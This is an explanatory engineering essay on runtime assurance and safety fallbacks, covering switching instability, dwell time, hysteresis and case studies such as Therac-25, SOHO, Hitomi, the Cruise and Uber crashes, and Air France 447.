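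Proving a system safe can reveal a requirement that its designers had overlooked. In an example from Slagel and colleagues, a vehicle starts from rest and must not pass a certain point. They found the limit on the time between checks only while proving the vehicle safe. If the point is L metres away and the vehicle can accelerate and brake at A m/s², the limit is √(L/A) seconds. To illustrate, if L is 50 and A is 8, the limit is 2.5 seconds. After accelerating fully for that long, the vehicle has covered 25 m and is moving at 20 m/s, so it needs the remaining 25 m to stop. If the checks are further apart, even the first could come too late.

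The published formula for the handover position in this example appears to contain a misprint, because it subtracts a time from a speed. With the same numbers and a check every 0.1 seconds, the handover should come 23 m from the start, but the printed formula gives 198 m, far beyond the point the vehicle must not pass. PVS checks only the formulas users give it, so engineers must still check that the software in the vehicle uses the same ones.

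*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) extends the framework to returning control and applies it to drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). In one example, a drone must stay inside a circular area. When it enters a warning ring near the edge, the baseline controller turns it back towards the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. At 20 m/s, with a check every half second and a radius of 50 m, that would be 110 m.

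They prove only that, under their rule for switching back, the advanced controller can regain control in some possible course of events, whereas SOTER requires that it always will. They also say they do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in industry.

### A learned controller on a real robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, show how far a real machine can depart from the model used in a proof. Their wheeled robot, designed for tasks such as parcel delivery, had to stay within 1 m of its path. They used one or two simple path-following programs as baseline controllers and computed in advance the states from which each could recover. With two, the decision module could start a recovery with the program that could recover from the larger set of states,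 then switch to the faster one.

They made the advanced controller fail on purpose, for instance by reversing its steering. Every 0.05 seconds, the module predicted where the proposed command would take the robot and checked whether a baseline controller could recover from there. In principle, it needs to predict only one step ahead. The table gives the largest distance from the path in any test, with the realistic simulation and the real robot on circular tracks:

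| Steps predicted | Simulation with the model used in the proof | More realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The one-step rule kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs with the original model. On the real robot it failed in every set-up, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A margin of ten steps was enough in the realistic simulation but not always on the real robot, where only 15 steps (0.75 seconds) worked every time. Jäger and colleagues found this margin by trial and error, so the proof does not cover it. They suggest adding the missing effects to the model so that the proof would include the margin.

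They then replaced the faulty controller with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and set the module to predict 12 steps ahead. In three runs on an outdoor track, the baseline controllers took control three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. These results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to learn much about rare failures, and the 12-step setting lies between one that had failed and one that had worked.

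The count of three takeovers also omits some at the start and end of the route, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to sudden jumps in the data and exclude from their analysis. These were probably false alarms. On a circular track, they identified one definite false alarm, which lasted a single step and occurred when the navigation software recalculated the path.

Such jumps matter because the recoverable set depends on how sharply the path bends, which the module estimates from nearby points on the path. If it uses few points, noise in the estimate causes false alarms. Using more points reduces the noise, but the module may then underestimate a sharp bend and hand over too late. For the real robot, Jäger and colleagues chose the larger number of points to avoid false alarms, accepting a greater risk of a late handover.

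## Errors made during the switch

A system that is safe in each of two modes can still be unsafe while switching between them. The switching layer usually has to change several settings, and they do not all change at once. If it changes them in the wrong order, or leaves one at its old value, the system ends up with a combination that belongs to neither mode. Rapid switching back and forth can also do harm, even when each switch goes as planned.

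### A radiation machine with two modes

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six patients. No authority officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the main account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and government records.

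The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the electrons struck a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped flattener evened out the beam. The flattener absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current used in electron mode, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam.

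| Beam current | Equipment in the beam path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Electron | Normal electron treatment |
| High | X-ray | Normal X-ray treatment |
| Low | X-ray | Far too small a dose |
| High | Electron | Massive overdose |

The Therac-25 turned the beam on only after set-up, so changing the current and moving the turntable in the wrong order did no harm by itself. The danger was that the software would treat a half-finished switch as complete. If the beam stayed on during a switch, the current would have to fall before the turntable moved on the way to electron mode, and the turntable would have to move before the current rose on the way to X-ray mode.

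### The editing race

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Most treatments used X-rays, so this was a common mistake. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries, and saw the message "beam ready".

Several programs shared the machine's computer and communicated through shared variables. One variable held the chosen mode and energy in two bytes. The turntable program read one byte, and the program that set the beam read the other. The fault then developed as follows:

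1. The operator entered X-ray mode. The beam program read its byte, chose the settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. During those eight seconds, the program was supposed to watch for edits. But it did so only while a certain flag was on, and it cleared the flag after the first of several short waits. It missed any edit after that.
3. The operator changed the mode to electron. Both the screen and the shared variable now had the correct mode.
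4. The turntable program read its byte and moved the electron equipment into place.
5. The beam program finished with the magnets, found that data entry was complete and moved on without reading its byte again.

The turntable was now in electron mode, but the beam was still set for X-ray mode. Apparently no program checked that the two matched. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of several actions happens first.

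When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations of the accident produced doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died of complications five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks after the treatment.

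Only a fast edit triggered the fault, which made it hard to find by testing. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. After it, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce it, but he had to practise before he could type fast enough to do so at will. Operators had earlier complained that data entry took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing return. This also made edits faster, which probably made the fault more likely.

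AECL's 1983 safety analysis assigned a probability of four in a billion to the event "Computer selects wrong mode". It did not justify the figure and seems to have covered only hardware failures.

### A counter that turned off a check

The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. While the machine was getting ready, a set-up program ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable each time. A second program checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. Leveson and Turner explain that the software therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

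This one-byte variable was a switching layer because it decided whether a safety check ran. It turned the check off about 0.4 per cent of the time. Each set-up involved several hundred passes, so the check was probably off at least once in most treatments. This did no harm as long as the turntable was in the right place.

On 17 January 1987 the turntable was in a third position, which has a mirror and a light for aligning the patient. The beam should never come on in this position. The operator pressed the "set" button just as the variable reached zero, and the machine fired at full X-ray strength with no target in place. The patient, who should have received 86 rads in total, died in April from complications of the overdose, according to University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

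These two faults do not explain all six overdoses. BTW Media lists the exact software path of the first three as unknown.

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault that killed patients in Tyler, but its software could not turn off the independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault was therefore only a nuisance, blowing fuses whenever a new class of students began to use the machine. The physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the unusual ways beginners edited their entries.

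AECL had left out some of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. In 1987 it added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong, which Leveson and Turner describe as protection against a wide range of hardware and software errors. Such a backup helps only while it stays independent of the software, but Leveson noted in *The Therac-25*, a review 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

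### How switching can make stable controllers unstable

Even if every switch is complete and correct, frequent switching can cause trouble of its own. Suppose that two numbers, x and y, measure how far a machine is from where it should be, so that both should be zero. With controller 1 in charge, they change at the rates

x′ = −0.1x + y and y′ = −10x − 0.1y.

With controller 2, the rates are

x′ = −0.1x + 10y and y′ = −x − 0.1y.

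Either controller alone brings both errors, x and y, to zero through an oscillation that shrinks by about 10 per cent per second. But controller 1 allows larger swings in y, and controller 2 allows larger swings in x. The table starts with x at 1 and y at 0, and gives the size of one error each time the other passes through zero, about every half second.

| Time | Controller 1 only | Controller 2 only | Alternating every half second |
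|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | x = 1 | x = 1 | x = 1 |
| 0.5 s | y = 3.0 | y = 0.30 | y = 3.0 |
| 1 s | x = 0.91 | x = 0.91 | x = 9.1 |
| 1.5 s | y = 2.7 | y = 0.27 | y = 27 |
| 2 s | x = 0.82 | x = 0.82 | x = 82 |

Controller 1 turns a small x into a larger y. Before controller 1 can turn that y back into a small x, controller 2 takes over and turns the y into an even larger x. The error triples every half second, although neither controller is faulty.

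If the switches are far enough apart, each controller has time to undo the damage. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that it is enough for switches to be far apart on average. Their argument uses a measure that behaves like stored energy: it is zero when the errors are zero and positive otherwise. Each controller has its own measure, which decays at a rate of at least λ while that controller is in charge. At a switch, the new controller's measure can be up to μ times the old one's. After N switches in t seconds, the stored energy is therefore at most

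μᴺ e^(−λt)

times its starting value. (Hespanha and Morse write the decay rate as 2λ₀.)

They assume that N is never more than N₀ + t/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. The limit on the stored energy then becomes

μ^N₀ e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t),

which shrinks over time if

τ > ln(μ)/λ.

If μ is 4 and λ is 0.5 per second, switches must be more than 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds, apart on average. For the two controllers in the table, suitable measures are 10x² + y² and x² + 10y². These give μ = 10 and λ = 0.2, so the average gap must exceed 11.5 seconds. Badly timed switches 11.4 seconds apart would still make the errors grow, so this limit isn't overcautious.

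Stability in this sense means only that the errors eventually die away. If μ is 4 and N₀ is 3, the formula allows a burst of switches to first raise the stored energy to 64 times its starting value, which may be far outside the safe limits. Engineers also have to check whether a result requires every interval between switches to meet the minimum or only the average interval. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show with a counterexample that a minimum can be long enough when every interval meets it but too short when only the average does.

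### Hysteresis and the cost of waiting

Noise is a common cause of rapid switching. Suppose a car's fallback takes over when the measured distance to an obstacle is below 30 m, and the reading can be wrong by 1 m either way. At a true distance of 30 m, the system may switch at almost every check. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to switch and another to switch back. If the fallback returns control only above 33 m, noise alone cannot make the system alternate. SOTER applies the same principle by returning control only in a smaller set of states.

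Hespanha and Morse analyse a version for choosing among several controllers. The switching layer keeps a running error score for each one, in which old errors gradually lose weight at a rate set by λ. It replaces the current controller only when that controller's score is at least 1 + h times the best score. In the long run, the average time between switches is then at least

ln(1 + h)/(2λm),

where m is the number of controllers and λ belongs to the scores, not to the stored energy. With two controllers and λ at 0.05 per second, h = 0.5 gives about 2 seconds and h = 1 gives about 3.5. But with h = 1, the system keeps a poor controller until its score is twice as bad as the best one. The result holds even when noise keeps the switching from ever settling down, which earlier analyses of hysteresis had not covered.

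A designer can instead fix a minimum time between switches. This is simpler but more dangerous, because the system may need to switch again before the time is up. Hespanha and Morse warn that in some nonlinear systems a forced wait can let the errors grow without limit in a finite time. In a more ordinary case, the braking car from the handover rule, moving at 20 m/s, travels 56 m during a wait of 2.8 seconds. Its handover distance was only 27.8 m, so it could hit the obstacle before the module was allowed to brake.

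The average dwell time condition does not require every interval to be long, so the system can switch to the fallback immediately and do all its waiting there. If it stays in the fallback for at least 5.6 seconds each time, there are at most two switches per 5.6 seconds in the long run, which satisfies the 2.8-second average. Some chatbots use a latched switch, which extends the wait until someone or something resets it. However, waiting in the fallback is safe only if the fallback suits the situation for that long.

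### Smooth transfer of control

A switch can also cause a jolt if the new controller starts from old data. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors and use it to calculate their commands. Suppose one controller is holding a valve 60 per cent open, while an idle controller's total corresponds to 20 per cent. If the idle controller takes over, the valve suddenly moves by 40 percentage points, although nothing in the plant has changed. To prevent this, engineers use a technique called bumpless transfer, in which they keep adjusting the idle controller's total so that its first command will match the one already in force.

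Another method is to blend the old command into the new one over a short time, but this can weaken a safeguard just when it is needed. The car in the braking example stops from 20 m/s in 25 m if it brakes fully at once, but needs 34.7 m if its braking builds up evenly over one second. An emergency system should therefore brake fully at once, or the handover rule should allow for the extra 9.7 m.

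Aircraft with duplicate flight computers also transfer control between them. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down in cruise, causing 22 minor injuries. Such a transfer may have contributed, but no official finding confirms it. BEA's early notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, stated that the event "likely" occurred during a switchover between elevator aileron computers. The later US preliminary report, as copied by NTSB Reports (2025), does not mention a switchover, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) names only a malfunction of the elevator aileron computer as a possible contributing factor. A recall after the incident covered around 6,000 aircraft, and its software fix essentially reversed a recent update, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*.

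## Fallback modes that do not fit the emergency

A timely, smooth switch can still end in a mode that makes things worse. Fallbacks are weak points partly because they rarely run. Everyday use soon exposes a fault in the main controller, but a wrong setting in a fallback can go unnoticed until the first emergency, especially since fallbacks usually get less testing. The emergency may also have already made the fallback's assumptions false, such as that a certain sensor works or that nobody is under the car.

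### SOHO: an emergency mode without its gyroscope

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) is a Sun-watching spacecraft run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA). Its operators lost contact with it on 25 June 1998. The NASA/ESA investigation (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft and traced the loss to errors on the ground.

SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring roll, its rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. The emergency mode used gyro A to control roll. Gyro B detected excessive roll and could trigger the emergency mode. The main computer used gyro C when it steered with thrusters. Gyros wear out, so the operators stopped gyro A when they didn't need it, and software restarted it if the emergency mode began.

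In February 1997 the operations team changed a command sequence so that it could also stop gyro A. The person who made the change left out the command that re-enables the restart function. Nobody used this option until 24 June 1998, when the team ran several maintenance tasks as one continuous sequence for the first time. A case study by NASA (2013) adds that a simulator had checked each software change separately, but not all of them together. A second faulty sequence left gyro B on a setting that multiplied its readings by 20, and this set off the following chain (times are US Eastern):

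| Time | Mode | What the mode assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:16 pm | Emergency mode: thrusters keep SOHO facing the Sun | Gyro A is running | Gyro B's false reading triggered the mode. Gyro A was stopped, but this did no visible harm yet |
| 10:20 pm | Recovery mode: the computer points SOHO with thrusters and a Sun sensor | Gyro A is running | After about 15 minutes the thrusters began to spin the spacecraft |
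| 10:35 pm | Emergency mode | Gyro A is running | Gyro B, now on the right setting, had correctly detected the roll. Engineers judged it faulty and switched it off |
| 12:20 am | Recovery mode | Gyro A is running | The roll grew with no alarm to stop it, until SOHO tilted more than 5° from the Sun |
| 12:38 am | Emergency mode | Gyro A is running | Control became unstable, and contact ended five minutes later |

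The thrusters fired because the computer was correcting for drift in a gyro that had stopped. Drift is the small reading a running gyro gives even when the spacecraft isn't rotating, and the computer subtracts it. Gyro A gave no reading, so subtracting a drift of about 0.6° per hour made the spacecraft appear to roll slowly. Over 15 minutes the apparent error reached about 0.15°, and the computer fired the thrusters to remove it. This started a real roll, which gyro A could not measure, so the apparent error remained and the thrusters kept firing.

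The engineers saw that gyro B showed a roll and gyro A did not. They could not tell from these readings alone which gyro was wrong, but the thruster firings and the changing Sun sensor data both supported gyro B. According to the investigators, checking whether gyro A was spinning at any time during a period of more than five hours would have saved the spacecraft.

The team also had time to check, since the emergency mode was designed to keep SOHO safe for at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. The investigators believe the team had become overconfident because SOHO had come through four earlier emergencies without lasting damage. Four successes are weak evidence, because a fallback that fails half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of working four times in a row. The team had also changed how gyro A worked, which made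 the earlier successes even weaker evidence.

The investigators recommended revalidating a whole operations script whenever any part of it changes. Engineers later recovered SOHO, and by December 1998 all its instruments were working (SOHO Re-Certification Board, *Conclusions and Recommendations*, 1998). The board called for more staff and stronger management, and warned that SOHO no longer had a spare roll gyro. Later that month the last gyro failed and the spacecraft entered its emergency mode again (ESA, *SOHO in safe mode*, 1998). Engineers then installed software that could control SOHO without gyros. When a computer reset triggered the emergency mode in November 1999, the team quickly regained control (ESA, *SOHO in safe mode*, 1999).

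### Hitomi: thrusters that sped up the spin

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency, reconstructs the sequence from radio data and simulations, because much of it happened while the satellite was out of contact. Hitomi had several levels of control to fall back through:

1. **Normal control.** Gyros measured rotation, and a camera called a star tracker corrected their drift. This assumed a steady supply of star tracker data. Just after 4 am Japanese time, following a turn to a new target, the computer restarted its drift estimate. The estimate briefly jumped, as it usually did, but this time the star tracker dropped out before it could bring the value down. The estimate stuck at 21.7° per hour. The computer used the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn the satellite, to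 cancel a rotation that did not exist, and so created a real one.
2. **Gyros alone.** If the star tracker disagreed with the computer's estimate by more than 1°, the computer ignored the star tracker. This assumed that the gyro-based estimate was the better one. At 21.7° per hour the error reached 1° in less than three minutes. The star tracker was working again after about four, but by then the computer rejected its correct readings.
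3. **Safe hold with the wheels.** This mode should have taken over when Hitomi turned too far from the Sun. The computer worked out the Sun's direction from its own wrong estimate instead of using the Sun sensor, so the condition was never met.
4. **Safe hold with thrusters.** The wheels kept storing momentum until they reached their limit shortly after 10 am. At that limit, the design passed almost directly through the third mode to this one, which assumed correct thruster settings. The settings were wrong, and the thrusters sped up the rotation until the solar panels broke off, about half an hour later.

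The thruster error was a matter of minus signs. The settings convert a request to turn the satellite into firing times for four thrusters, and these times should never be negative. JAXA gives a simplified example, in which the computer asks for a turning effect of 100 units in the negative direction about one axis:

| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time from the wrong settings | Time after the software's fuel-saving step |
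|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

To save fuel, the software subtracts the smallest of the four firing times from all of them. When the smallest is −100, this adds 100 to each, so thrusters 1 and 3 fire instead of 2 and 4 and push the satellite in the positive direction. If Hitomi was already spinning in that direction, every attempt to slow it made it spin faster.

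Operators had sent these settings to the satellite on 28 February, after it extended a long boom that changed its balance. The person who calculated them was doing the job for the first time, using developers' tools that had no manual, and did not know that the minus signs had to be removed. A colleague was supposed to test the result on a simulator but did not understand that the new settings needed checking, and the error stayed in the fallback settings for 27 days.

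The third mode would probably have saved Hitomi, because switching to it also reset the drift estimate. The designers chose not to trigger it with the Sun sensor because they feared false alarms. The sensor was accurate only within 20° of the Sun, while ordinary observations could take the satellite up to 30° away, and needless switches would have reduced observing time. Their choice prevented some false alarms in this gentler fallback but made the satellite more likely to end up in the harsher one.

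Afterwards, JAXA told its other projects not to let a computer ignore a star tracker for long, and to check a satellite's orientation against something independent, such as the Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels. Operators must test any new settings that were not verified before launch on a simulator or an equivalent before sending them. JAXA also separated the jobs of project manager and chief scientist, because one person had been responsible for both safety and scientific results.

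### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Most of the technical detail comes from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and made public. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet-law centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines its timings with those in a law firm's report:

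| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and registers a side collision |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
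| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car had two possible fallbacks, an emergency stop and a pullover. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the relevant laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It treated a side impact as less severe and selected the pullover.

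Even then, the car did not need to move. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. If the car had located the impact correctly, or if its map had been right, it would probably have stayed still. Recognising the object as a person would not have helped, because the software already treated every unidentified object as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response.

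The stop that ended the dragging was partly luck. The condition that triggered it was meant to detect faults in the car, and the pedestrian's legs happened to meet that condition by causing a wheel-speed mismatch. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should not move again until remote staff have assessed the scene, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) repeats the point. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured a quick pullover because its stranded cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and drawn public criticism. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only a stable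 stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and reaching that stop can be dangerous.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the first such collision happened. The chance of at least one by then would have been about 39 per cent at a rate of one in 10 million miles, but only 5 per cent at one in 100 million. The more optimistic end of Cruise's range therefore looks doubtful, though a single collision is not enough to rule it out.

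### Uber: braking switched off and delayed

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving so that the two would not interfere with each other.

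Uber's system could brake too, but false alarms had been causing needless hard braking, so Uber added a one-second delay after the system detected an emergency. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. After that, the system braked hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed down gradually.

The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, which made it hard to predict that she would cross its path. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the delay lasted until 0.2 seconds before it. By then no braking could have avoided the collision, so the system gave its warning and began to slow the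 car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking at a phone and braked only after the impact.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car was moving at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at once at 7 m/s², the most Uber's system was allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. This ignores the time brakes take to build up force, but also the extra time the pedestrian would have had to move clear.

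The factory emergency braking system might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The design had left the operator as the only safeguard that could act in time. Uber later removed the delay, allowed its system to brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

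### Wrong, wrongly selected or missing

| Case | What was wrong with the fallback | What would probably have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SOHO | Sound design, but the gyro it needed was off. A false alarm selected it first | Staying in the emergency mode until someone had checked gyro A |
| Hitomi | The gentle fallback did not start in time, and the last one had wrong settings | Safe hold with the wheels, triggered by the Sun sensor |
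| Cruise | The right fallback existed, but the software selected the other one | An emergency stop, with no further movement until a person had checked |
| Uber | No automatic fallback could brake hard in time | Immediate braking by either system |

Running the fallback in a test, with its current settings, would have exposed the faults in SOHO and Hitomi, but not Cruise's, because the pullover and the emergency stop both worked as designed. Finding Cruise's fault would have required simulating collisions with people in awkward positions, such as low on the ground. At Uber, the gap resulted from deliberate decisions, and the designers needed to ask which safeguard would act during the second when their own system waited.

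### The limits of failing safe

Engineers often advise designers to make a system "fail safe", so that any failure leaves it in a harmless state. The advice would have helped in both car crashes. The Cruise car should have stayed still because a person was under it, and the car in Tempe should have begun braking as soon as it recognised the emergency.

Braking hard and stopping in the road are not always safe responses. When NHTSA investigated Cruise cars for braking too hard and for getting stuck in the road, it noted that both can increase the risk of a crash. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and one that stops in the road after a minor collision may block an ambulance.

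A spacecraft has even less to fall back on, because it cannot just switch off. It must keep its solar panels in sunlight and its equipment within certain temperatures, which usually takes active control. SOHO's emergency mode needed working thrusters and a gyro to keep the craft steady. For Hitomi, doing nothing would have been safer in the short run than firing the thrusters. It was turning at only 22° per hour, which is less than one rotation every 16 hours, and it was still in radio contact shortly before the final switch. But its power was falling and its wheels were almost at their limit, so it could not have continued like that for long.

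Where no state is always safe, designers can compare what each fallback would cost if the diagnosis behind it were wrong. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm from dragging that person, and B the harm from blocking the lane until remote staff have looked. Waiting is better when

pD > B.

If, for illustration, dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait unless the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. The Cruise car had just run over something it was programmed to treat as a possible pedestrian, so the chance was far higher than that. Remote staff were on the line within five seconds, so waiting would have done little harm. In a burning tunnel, waiting would be much more harmful, and moving might be the right choice.

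## Operators who misjudge which protections are active

A fallback that suits the emergency can still fail if operators don't know that it has taken over or what it leaves unprotected. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode is active or what it will do. A pilot who wrongly expects the computers to prevent a stall may cause a fatal one by flying in a way that would be safe if that protection were active.

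Operators can misjudge which protections are active when a mode changes without a command. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot commands a climb rate that the aircraft cannot sustain at a safe speed, the autopilot switches to a mode that prioritizes speed, and the climb rate can change sharply. A command given for another purpose can also change the mode unexpectedly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Its pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one, which put it into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this only 10 seconds before impact.

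A display may also leave the mode unclear. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods examined, pilots enter either a descent rate or a descent angle in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5°. At 150 knots, a 2.5° descent is only about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who misreads the mode could descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

Finally, an operator may know which mode is active but misunderstand what it does. This is hard to detect from outside, because the operator's actions look normal until the mode does something unexpected.

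### What pilots knew in the simulator

Sarter and Woods first asked 737-300 pilots at one airline about surprises from the flight management system, which can steer the aircraft along a programmed route. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so the true percentages may be lower.

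The researchers then built the reported problems into a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time, with an instructor as the second pilot. Fourteen had airline experience with this kind of automation, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Unusual tasks went much worse:

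| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 disconnected the autothrottle at once |
| Predict the main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
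| Explain the effect of losing the descent signal below 1,500 feet | 15 per cent knew |

The autothrottle sets engine thrust automatically. Below 64 knots on take-off, if the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it when they described what they would do. One of the four who did thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

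In another test, the observer cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The corresponding indications vanished from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even while looking straight at it. Some pilots were also unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These results are useful because the researchers tested what pilots understood instead of inferring it from an accident. But the pilots were volunteers, the simulator was a simple training device, and several tests asked about hypothetical events. The experiment therefore shows that the gaps were common in this group, but not how often they cause problems in flight.

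Researchers used eye tracking to study 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode indications, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at an indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode even when the display shows it clearly and correctly.

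### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from cruising altitude into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. French investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and changed from normal law to alternate law 2. This removed high angle-of-attack protection, which would have prevented a stall even with the sidestick fully back, and left only a stall warning.

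The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The final report by BEA sets out the sequence (times are UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying pulls the nose up, and the stall warning soon sounds briefly |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds and then reads out "alternate law" |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying keeps pulling. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet and then begins to fall |
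| About 02:11:45 | The captain has just returned. The measured speeds become invalid, and the warning stops |
| About 02:12:15 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again, and the warning returns |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

The measured speeds disagreed for only about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law because the change of law was latched.

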